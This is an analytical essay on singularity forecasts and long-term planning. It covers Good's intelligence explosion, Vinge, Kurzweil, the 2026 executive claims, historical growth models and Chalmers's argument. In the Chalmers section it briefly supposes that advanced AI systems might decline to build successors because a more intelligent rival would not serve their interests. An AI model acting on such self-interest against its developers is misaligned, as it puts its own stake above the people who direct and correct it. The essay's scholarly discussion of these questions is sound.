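# Singularity forecasts and what they mean for long-term planning

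## What a singularity forecast claims

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), changes the world so fast that past experience is no longer a guide to what comes next. A singularity forecast is a prediction that such a period will begin soon. Despite the name, it need not involve anything infinite. Farming and industry each brought a *transition*, or lasting jump in the pace of growth or change. Singularity forecasters expect a third transition, larger and much quicker than either.

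Singularity forecasts matter outside computing because many ordinary decisions depend on a guess about the world several decades from now. A thirty-year-old who pays into a pension is guessing that money, markets and retirement will work in roughly the familiar way in the 2060s. That guess may be badly off if a singularity forecast is right, but anyone who stops saving because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong may not have enough money in old age.

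### Four ideas under one name

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe technological progress is in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam, a friend and fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not continue in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's, not von Neumann's. The passage is a single sentence, and it follows a remark that humanity might one day lose interest in abstract science. It gives no mechanism or date and does not mention thinking machines.

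Seven years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) proposed a mechanism. It described a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good, a statistician, called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. The term is still used, and it means a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability driven by *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems contribute to the design of better AI systems, with or without human help. How an intelligence explosion would affect wages or governments is a separate question.

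*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) joined the two ideas. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote the essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium and quoted both Ulam's sentence and Good's passage. He described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded", because minds greater than human ones will be driving events. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have meant ordinary progress, and he thought this missed the essential point, because without superhuman intelligence the world would get only a glut of technical riches. He listed four possible routes to that intelligence: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", people and computers linked so closely that the pair counts as superhuman, and biological improvements to the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

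In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil, an inventor and researcher at Google, forecasts a more benign singularity, in which humans merge with technology. He expects that around 2045, nanotechnology will connect human brains to layers of artificial neurons in the cloud and enormously multiply human intelligence. He bases the date on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which information technology gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He uses "singularity" as a metaphor and says that rates of change will not become infinite. He agrees that people cannot grasp such a shift with their present intelligence, but he expects them to gain intelligence fast enough to adapt, whereas Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after the first superhuman mind appeared.

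Any one of these ideas could be true without the others. Machines might improve one another very quickly while economists still predicted the effects fairly well, in which case Good would be right about an intelligence explosion and Vinge would be wrong about unpredictability. People might merge with computers over a century without any runaway improvement in machines. These differences matter a lot for planning. A saver who believes Kurzweil should expect to be alive in 2060 and to have some use for money, while a saver who believes Vinge has no basis for expecting anything in particular.

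### How people used the word in 2026

In 2026 the word "singularity" moved from futurist books into company announcements. Shivam dates the main ones in *AI singularity explained*. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said on 20 May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk posted on 22 July that "We are in the Singularity". In a podcast released on 25 July, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).

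The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, a survey of the reaction that August, presents these claims alongside the objections. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed the talk as speculative and "made up". Shivam records that in March Huang had said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability in every area, had effectively arrived. The two statements are compatible because AGI is a level of ability, and a system at that level might or might not set off an intelligence explosion.

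Altman had been more careful in a June 2025 essay, where he described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from an AI system that rewrites its own code with no human involved. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed the threshold had been crossed, because Altman still gave March 2028 as the date by which AI could be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research.

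The most systematic objection came from Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he complained that none of the executives had defined the term, then tried the available definitions one by one. He argued that technology has not passed beyond human control, because people can still switch it off, and that people have not merged with machines. To test for Good's machine, which would outdo any human expert at anything, he used ten tasks he had drawn up for a bet eighteen months before. By his count, AI could do no more than two, though the figure deserves some caution because he was a party to the bet. On Vinge's definition, the point where foresight fails, he offered little beyond agreement with someone else's post, but his complaint about the executives' failure to define the term was fair in July.

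In October, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a lecture in *Import AI 477* that he had given at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up, and said 2026 had brought convincing evidence that this had begun. He quoted Vinge's line about discarded models in support, but his definition is much weaker than Vinge's. People who find it hard to keep up can still make forecasts, and Clark made several and advised his audience to prepare. He also describes himself as both a narrator of AI progress and one of the people behind it, which is a reason to assess his evidence separately from his conclusion.

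In one version of the claim, no evidence available at the time could show whether the singularity had happened. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compared the singularity to a black hole, where a traveller who falls in crosses the point of no return without noticing. He may be right, but planners can't act on an event that nobody can detect. It is more useful to ask how fast some quantity is growing and whether the growth is speeding up.

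### A growth equation

A short equation covers most of the possibilities:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of technology, AI capability, or economic output. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, and the constant k sets the general pace. The *growth exponent* r measures how strongly the present level of A feeds back into its own growth.

Suppose A takes 12 months to double. The next doubling requires twice as much growth, but A now grows 2^r times as fast, so this doubling takes 2/2^r = 2^(1−r) times as long as the first. The same ratio holds between each later doubling and the one before it.

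At r = 1 the ratio is 1 and every doubling takes 12 months, which is *exponential growth*. At r = 1.5 the ratio is 0.71, so the doublings get shorter, which is *hyperbolic growth*. At r = 0.5 the ratio is 1.41, so each doubling takes longer than the last, though A keeps rising for ever.

| Growth exponent r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | about 75 years |
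| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | about 40 months |

Ten doublings multiply A by roughly a thousand, so the table compares three ways of reaching the same level. If the doubling times in the bottom row kept shrinking by the same ratio forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 12/(1 − 0.71) months, or about 41 months when the ratio is not rounded. A would be infinite at that date. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and the technological use of the word borrows from theirs.

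No real process reaches that point. At r = 1.5 the twentieth doubling would take half a day and the thirtieth less than half an hour. Factories take time to build and experiments take time to run, so a *bottleneck*, a slow step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become, will eventually pull the process off the curve. The 41 months are a property of the formula, so a forecaster has to defend a claim about how many doublings the process completes before it leaves the curve, and how quickly. The number matters because two or three extra doublings of AI capability would be significant for the industry, while ten might transform the economy.

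This also makes the distinction between r = 1 and anything above it somewhat less important. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the first thousandfold increase in A takes 7.5 years at r = 1.1, 10 years at r = 1, and about 14 years at r = 0.9, even though A reaches infinity in about 15 years at r = 1.1 and never does at r = 1. A planner could cope with errors of this size in r more easily than with a mistake about how much A grows before its growth slows.

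A singularity forecast does not require r above 1 either. Kurzweil's forecast, as stated, is exponential. A transition could also be a jump in k, from steady growth to much faster steady growth.

A may not be a single quantity. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argue, as reported in The Week, that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If so, different abilities may have different exponents, and a doubling in one need not speed up the others. Even with a single ability, the choice of scale matters. If a quantity doubles every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so two analysts can plot the same data as steady progress or as an explosion.

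### Long projects and four kinds of date

A *long-horizon project* is one whose costs come now and whose benefits come mostly after a decade or more. Retirement saving is the most common example. Others include a sea wall, a search for a vaccine that may need twenty years of laboratory work, and a charitable endowment that spends only its income. A three-year shop lease is not a long-horizon project, because the tenant will have had most of the benefit before the dates that all but the very earliest forecasts give for a singularity.

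Whether a forecast matters to a long-term project depends on which event it dates, and much of the public argument conflates events that could be decades apart. Suppose a laboratory builds an AI system that designs medicines better than the best chemists. The capability exists as soon as the system is finished, but most drug companies will use it only after they have bought it, learned to trust it and reorganised around it. World output might grow faster later still, or not noticeably at all, because medicine is one industry among many and patients in a trial would respond no sooner than before. Growth of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate, is called *explosive growth*. A forecast might also date the point at which human decisions stop mattering because AI systems settle the outcome whatever people choose.

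That last date could come before some of the others. Vinge thought that the world might be in a "Post-Human era" within a month or two of the first superhuman mind, or even a day or two, which would leave no time for companies to adopt anything or for statisticians to record any growth. On other views, machines far better than any scientist could exist for a generation while parliaments and courts still decided what to do with them.

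Most of the famous dates, including Good's (the twentieth century) and Vinge's (2005 to 2030), are for the arrival of a capability. Kurzweil gives two dates, with human-level AI by 2029 and the merger around 2045. Objections to a forecast often concern a different milestone. Marcus pointed to employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. That is evidence about use, and it would hold even if a laboratory had a far stronger system that nobody outside had used. His point about the off switch concerns control. Similarly, a forecaster who expects AGI in 2030 may not disagree with an economist who expects no jump in growth before 2050.

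A vaccine researcher should worry about when a machine could do the search for a vaccine and when laboratories would let it. For a pension fund, growth in economic output matters far more, because wages and investment returns depend on it. The trustees of a permanent endowment have to consider whether trustees' decisions will still have any effect.

There are three competing views of what is coming. The first is that growth has sped up in a few enormous jumps in the past, and another jump would fit the pattern. The second is that AI that can do AI research will shorten the wait for its successor, and each successor will shorten it again. The third is that change will be gradual, because bottlenecks, harder problems and slow institutions will hold even very capable AI to a pace at which long plans still make sense.

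## The case from accelerating history

Some people expect economic growth to jump again because it sped up at the farming and industrial transitions. If whatever caused those increases is still at work, today's growth of a few per cent a year is only the latest stage. People were making this argument decades before AI could write fluent text, and most versions of it do not depend on how AI works.

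### How big the earlier transitions were

Measured by population growth, the farming and industrial transitions were about equally large. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) starts with 4 million people in 10,000 BCE. *WEEK 2* (DeLong 2026), the notes for a graduate course in economic history, gives a round figure of 200 million for the farming age. That is a fiftyfold increase, and the population has since grown about fortyfold, to a little over 8 billion.

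Farming and industry had very different effects on how people lived. In the farming age, better technology led to more people rather than better lives, and DeLong notes that people who switched from foraging to growing wheat, rice and maize became shorter, sicker and more unequal. Industry eventually raised both population and living standards. Luke Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017) compared long-run measures of health, income, energy use, military power and political freedom, and found that most of the change came in the last few centuries. DeLong's *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013) goes further, agreeing with Shalizi, a statistician, that the singularity has already happened, in the long nineteenth century.

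### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, treats history as a few eras of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits three exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years. His formula allows a new growth mode to replace the old one abruptly or blend with it slowly. He also added the growth of animal brains as a fourth, earlier mode, though he acknowledged that brain size is not directly comparable with output.

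| Growth mode | Became dominant | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BCE | 34 million years | |
| Foraging | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | about 4900 BCE | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 2020 CE | 6.3 years | about 145 times |
| A next mode, if one comes | | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 145 to 250 times |

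The bottom row is industry's doubling time divided by each of the three earlier speed-ups. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson calls the inference weak and puts the new mode's doubling time in days rather than years. He illustrates how strange this would be in the earlier version, with a new mode that first becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before.

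Hanson argues that a new growth mode begins as a small sector inside the old economy. Most fast-growing sectors slow down when they reach the limits of the surrounding economy, but very rarely one changes the economy so thoroughly that everything else speeds up to match it. Science may be an example. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

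The change can also be slow by the standards of a human life. When output doubles every 909 years, it grows by only about 2% in a thirty-year generation, so a farmer in 3000 BCE had no reason to plan for a different world, even though farming had sped up growth by a factor of hundreds. Industry changed societies within a lifetime. A growth mode that doubled output every two weeks would double it about 26 times during a one-year lease.

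The estimate of when the next mode will arrive is much weaker than the estimate of its speed. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, its successor would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. When Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900, it got industry's eventual doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years. But it put industry's dominance forty years too late and predicted a 22-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, compared with 37-fold in his data.

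The model did not do well in a further test, the two decades since. Hanson's formula implies that world output should have doubled about every 13 years between 2000 and 2019, with the doubling time falling toward 6.3 years. In Roodman's figures, output doubled once, over the full 19 years. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hanson used a series by DeLong (1998) that multiplies growth in output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for goods that did not exist before then. DeLong called the factor somewhat arbitrary. It adds two doublings to the same period from which Hanson estimated the growth rate of the industrial era.

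### The doomsday equation

The other way to read the record is as one smooth curve that has been steepening all along. The best-known version is *Doomsday* (1960), by Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois. *Doomsday* starts by contrasting people with animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off as the bottle fills. People can talk and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at keeping its members alive, and so might grow faster.

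They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Since the power is so close to 1, the equation amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026. Each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, which corresponds to a growth exponent r of about 2. The typical error over two thousand years was 7%. As the denominator approaches zero, the population goes to infinity, and the date on which this happens is Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of five and a half years either way. The choice of a Friday the 13th suggests that the engineers were partly joking, as does their remark that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death".

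For a while the equation did very well. In 1994, about halfway to the doomsday date, world population was higher than the equation predicted, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*. For 2000, with 26.87 years left, the equation gives 6.9 billion people, but the actual number was about 6.1 billion. For the start of 2025, with 1.87 years left, it gives 96 billion, but the actual number was about 8.2 billion. For early October 2026, five weeks before the date, it gives about 1.7 trillion.

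The formula's error grew from 13% in 2000 to more than 1,000% by 2025. Its fit up to the 1990s had given excellent grounds for trusting it, which is a serious problem for every later argument that relies on how well a curve fits the past.

### Which link broke

The economist Michael Kremer explained the engineers' equation with a two-step economic model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). First, each person has some chance of finding a useful idea that everyone can then use, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. Second, before modern times people lived near subsistence, so better technology supported more people instead of making each of them richer. If a 1% improvement in technology supports a fixed percentage more people, population grows at a percentage rate proportional to its size, as in that equation.

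Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports the result as an exponent r of 2.22, using data up to 1960. Kremer also compared societies that had lost contact with one another and found that those with larger starting populations later developed faster. This comparison is better evidence than a fitted curve because it bears on the cause of the acceleration, though there are only a handful of such societies.

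In this loop, more people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. The last link failed. According to Roodman, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. One common explanation is that technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and schooled them for longer. Output kept rising, but people used it to raise their living standards.

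The link could not have held much longer anyway. The equation required population to grow by 4% a year in 2002 and by 14% in 2020. Few countries have ever sustained 4%, and women cannot bear children fast enough to reach 14%. Extra births would also take about twenty years to produce more researchers.

In the Slate Star Codex essay *1960*, Alexander (2019) argues that AI could repair the loop. Industrial machinery made up for some of the lost population growth, but more money still could not add researchers faster than families and universities produced them. If AI systems can do research, economic output can be turned directly into researchers. A reader reviewing *1960* explains that this might work better than the original loop because AI systems can be copied, so births no longer limit the number of researchers.

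The reply is sound, but it changes the kind of argument being made. Two thousand years of population data were supposed to show that acceleration would continue whatever its cause. The revised argument depends on the specific claim that AI can replace people in generating ideas, which population data cannot confirm.

### From population to output

Roodman wrote his study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how seriously to take the possibility of explosive growth. He replaced population with gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thought it a better measure of the capacity to innovate. His main series begins at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which assumes 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

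He explains why growth would accelerate using ordinary economics with one change, which is that the economy also reinvests in technology. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles the first three, which doubles output, as if there were now two copies of the economy. If it also doubles its technology, each copy produces twice as much, so output rises to 4. In the next generation there is four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6. Output is then 6 × 6 = 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

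Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman shows that if technology and every other input depend on output, steady growth almost never occurs, and the economy tends either to explode or to decay. He concludes that theory explains acceleration more easily than it explains the constant growth of the last two centuries in rich countries. This is a fair objection to treating 2% annual growth as natural, although the theory may instead be missing something that keeps growth steady.

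Roodman's statistical model adds chance. A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which changes its later growth, so one shock can shift the whole path. He represented these shocks with mathematics borrowed from finance and fitted the model to the GWP series. The estimated exponent was r = 1.55, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the last. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In runs from 10,000 BCE, the median year in which output became infinite was 1527, and in one run this happened before 3000 BCE. In runs from 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

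That range is too narrow for planning. It accounts for the randomness of history and the imprecision of the fit but, as Roodman says, not for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form. His estimate that the chance of no explosion ever is about 1 in 10⁶⁹ also leaves out that possibility, so nobody should use it as a probability about the real world.

Some evidence suggests that the model's form is wrong. Roodman refitted the model repeatedly, each time using only the data available up to some date, and compared its prediction with the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90% of the simulated paths, so nineteenth-century growth was faster than the model predicted. The four observations since 1990 were all low relative to the simulated paths. On a smooth curve with his exponent that reaches its singularity in 2047, output would have doubled in the 13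 years before 2019, but the actual doubling took 19 years. Hanson's model, which uses quite different mathematics, overestimated recent growth by the same amount.

A commenter on *Hyperbolic growth*, a post about the same pattern, makes the objection with older data. World output grew by a little under 6% a year in 1955 and has doubled four times since. In earlier history, four doublings always brought faster growth, but this time the growth rate fell by almost half.

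Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. Inventions take time to spread, and when his model included natural resources that the economy could use up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He interprets the model's 2047 date as a sign that the economy is unstable over the long run and could grow or shrink sharply, with AI as the most likely cause of rapid growth.

Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, makes an argument about limits to growth that does not need a fitted curve. At 2% a year, the economy doubles every 35 years. In 8,200 years it would double 234 times, growing to about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms by his count, so each atom would have to support more than one economy the size of today's world economy. Karnofsky considers this impossible, or close to it. Since 8,200 years is short compared with the age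 of our species, he concludes that the present growth rate is a brief and unusual episode.

The arithmetic is right and the conclusion is hard to avoid, but the argument is less useful than it looks because it is consistent with very different futures. The present phase of growth could end early, by speeding up and hitting physical limits, or fade over several thousand years. A pension fund that assumes 2% growth until 2080 is assuming fewer than two of the 234 doublings.

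### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil applies his law of accelerating returns to evolution as a whole, not only to the price of computing. Each stage produces tools that the next stage uses, as when language let people pass on crafts. Any one technology follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off, but by then another has replaced it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so the overall trend continues. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its first year.

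Progress in this sense has no natural unit, so he supported the law with lists of milestones, such as the first cells, the first mammals, writing, printing and the computer. He plotted the time between each milestone and the next against how long ago the earlier one happened. On logarithmic scales the points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking toward zero near the present.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose list of milestones Kurzweil had used, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that the plot depends on which events somebody judged important enough to list. He also thinks the growth of complexity follows an S-curve of its own and will slow.

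People remember the recent past in more detail, which skews their judgement of which events were important. Suppose a historian lists five important events from the last hundred years, five from the nine hundred years before that, and five from the nine thousand years before that. The gaps between events will shrink steadily toward the present, and the plot will be close to a straight line, even if important events have always happened at the same rate. A similar list made in 1900 would have pointed to a singularity around 1900. Combining many people's lists does not help if they all leave out older events in the same way. Kurzweil's figures for the price of computing do not have this weakness, but they cover only one industry.

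### One curve or several jumps

The most thorough criticism of the historical argument came from within the community that had adopted it. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* challenges the claim that, until the twentieth century, the economy's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size.

Part of his criticism concerns the data, since most estimates of ancient population are educated guesses. Roodman quotes a passage from the most widely used set which insists that the numbers were not pulled out of the sky, and then adds, "Well, not often." Estimates of ancient output add little independent evidence, because economists derive them mainly from the population figures. Without better numbers, nobody can tell whether growth was already accelerating in the centuries before the industrial revolution, the period when a smooth curve and a sudden jump would look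 most different.

Hanson's forecast for the next growth mode depends heavily on his guess at the doubling time for foraging, which he bases on estimates of 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE. DeLong's course notes put the number of foragers at 10,000 only 75,000 years ago, though the two figures may not cover the same populations. Growth from DeLong's starting point to 4 million people in 10,000 BCE implies a doubling every 7,300 years. Farming would then have sped up growth about 8 times rather than 250. If the next mode sped up growth over industry by a similar factor, its doubling time would be about nine months instead of two weeks.

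Garfinkel also argues that separate jumps may describe history better than one curve. He collected radiocarbon studies suggesting that farming brought a distinct acceleration in each of several regions. In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he names Hanson's three exponentials as the neatest alternative. He thinks it more likely that growth within each era was irregular, under a rough ceiling that farming and then industry raised.

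In his reply in the same discussion, Roodman concedes that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and his own model's trouble with 1820 supports this. He reasonably objects that Garfinkel is arguing against the special case r = 2, whereas the curve also reaches infinity at Roodman's own estimate of 1.55. He also points out that jumps give little reason to rule out a singularity. If each jump multiplies the speed of growth by a hundred, the next two could come within days of each other.

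Other researchers have found breaks in the record too. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen, 2015) fits population with three separate hyperbolic curves, the last of which ended in 1950. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity, or how much an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage, and that this amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds the same straight-line pattern across countries. Between steps, this corresponds to r = 0 in the growth equation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more technology always speeds up progress.

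Karnofsky still thinks acceleration fits the past reasonably well, though in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, he calls the evidence ambiguous. For someone planning a project, the choice between smooth acceleration and Garfinkel's jumps mainly affects the forecast date. A planner can extend a smooth curve to a particular year, such as 2047, but two jumps some seven thousand years apart are too few to estimate how long the wait for a third will be. Someone who accepts Garfinkel's picture and still expects a transition by mid-century needs present-day evidence that something is about to raise the ceiling again.

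## The case from machines that improve machines

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on AI systems helping to design better AI systems, a mechanism that people can examine now, rather than on a historical growth curve. If the mechanism works, change could speed up enormously even if the agricultural and industrial revolutions were unrelated accidents. The argument fails if the mechanism doesn't work, however closely a curve fits ten thousand years of output figures.

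### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He concluded that once people had built one, they would never need to invent anything else.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out a step that Good had left implicit. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can produce one more intelligent than any that people can produce. Since people produced the first such machine, it can produce one more intelligent than itself.

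Good compared his machine with individual people, but building an AI system takes hundreds or thousands of people working together. A machine could be a better engineer than anyone alive and still do the job worse than a laboratory with a thousand staff. Running thousands of copies would probably make up the difference, but then the argument depends on how many copies the available chips can run, which does not follow from Good's definition.

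Chalmers's own version uses three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues as follows:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Every line includes the qualification "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities to create other intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so even if the argument is sound, AI++ might not arrive until 2300. Chalmers himself guessed in 2010 that human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, though he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

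Chalmers gives two reasons to expect AI at all. The brain appears to be a machine, and if people eventually simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the simulation will be an AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, object that a machine could behave intelligently and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour alone. He is right to do so for planning, because a drug designed by a machine works equally well whether or not the machine has a mind.

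The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. Neither is simulating a brain, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning seems extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Companies built today's leading AI systems with machine learning, so the premise that AI will lead to AI+ looks safer now than when Chalmers wrote.

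### The step that has to repeat

Chalmers gets from AI+ to AI++ by imagining a chain in which each system builds a significantly more intelligent successor. The chain continues only if greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this assumption the *proportionality thesis* and considers it the most crucial one in the argument.

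If each system is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. If returns diminish instead, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21%. Both sequences begin with the same 10% improvement, so the first successful round of self-improvement gives very little information about which one will follow.

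Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious problem with the structure of his argument. He replies that small differences in ability can have very large effects, and notes that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person would have designed nothing important. The example is weaker than it looks because Turing worked when the basic ideas of computing were still undiscovered. An equally talented researcher today has to work on the problems that several generations of computer scientists have left unsolved.

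The argument also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, since an explosion on one scale can be steady progress on a logarithmic one. Chalmers accepts this and restricts his claim to scales that fit ordinary judgements about who is more intelligent. He also shows that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. It requires only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about.

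The link between programming ability and other abilities matters most to a planner, because programming ability might explode while the ability to settle wars or predict the weather barely improved. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities would be linked to make the explosion interesting, but he calls the extent of the link an open question. He also notes that the link can be indirect, since a system that is poor at chemistry might still be very good at building one that excels at it.

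### What Chalmers allows might stop it

Some of Chalmers's defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, while others involve motives. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might forbid it. AI+ systems might also decline to build successors, either because people designed them that way or because they judged that a more intelligent rival was not in their interests.

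Chalmers considers motives the most likely obstacle, though he doubts that a ban would last indefinitely. When he discussed the question at West Point, the American military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not block such research, because a foreign power might then get there first. The discussion was informal, and governments have options besides racing or abstaining, including agreements with one another.

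The argument still has content despite its list of defeaters, because Chalmers counts only things that stop systems from using an ability they have. If AI systems turned out to be unable to improve on themselves, his conclusion would be false. A forecaster who accepts the argument still has to estimate how likely people are to hold back, and the premises don't help with that.

### A model of research

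Chalmers's argument gives no speeds. To get them, Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The other two symbols describe ways in which research yields less than expected.

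The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort, since two teams may work on the same idea without knowing it, and for the extra time larger groups spend on coordination. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, if λ = 0.7.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before, which is 1.4 times as long at β = 0.5 and twice as long at β = 1. With a fixed workforce and any β above zero, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. In Jones's theory it has kept growing because the population, and with it the number of researchers, has grown.

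AI changes where the researchers come from. Suppose AI systems can do research as well as people, and let A stand for their computational efficiency, meaning how much work they do with a given amount of computing. Total AI labour is then

L = CA

where C is the computing power that a laboratory devotes to research. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives

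dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r with r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, which speeds up the next doubling by a factor of 2^λ, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas, which slows the next doubling by a factor of 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller.

The table works out two cases with the same λ, assuming that the first doubling takes 12 months.

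| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Growth exponent, r = 1 + λ − β | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| First five doublings, in months | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4, 27.6 |
| Time for ten doublings | about 6 years | about 30 years |
| Ratio λ/β | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The bottom row is included because the letter r has two meanings. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use it for what is λ/β in this model, roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Both versions of r exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values usually differ. An estimate of 1.4 on Eth and Davidson's definition could correspond to a growth exponent of only 1.2. The two are equal at β = 1, which makes the mix-up harder to spot.

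The slowdown in the fading case, with β = 1, depends on holding C constant. If a laboratory's computing power instead doubles every year, progress stops slowing and settles at about 2.3 doublings of efficiency a year, because new chips keep adding AI researchers faster than ideas run out. So an exponent below 1 implies a slowdown only if the supply of chips stops growing or grows slowly.

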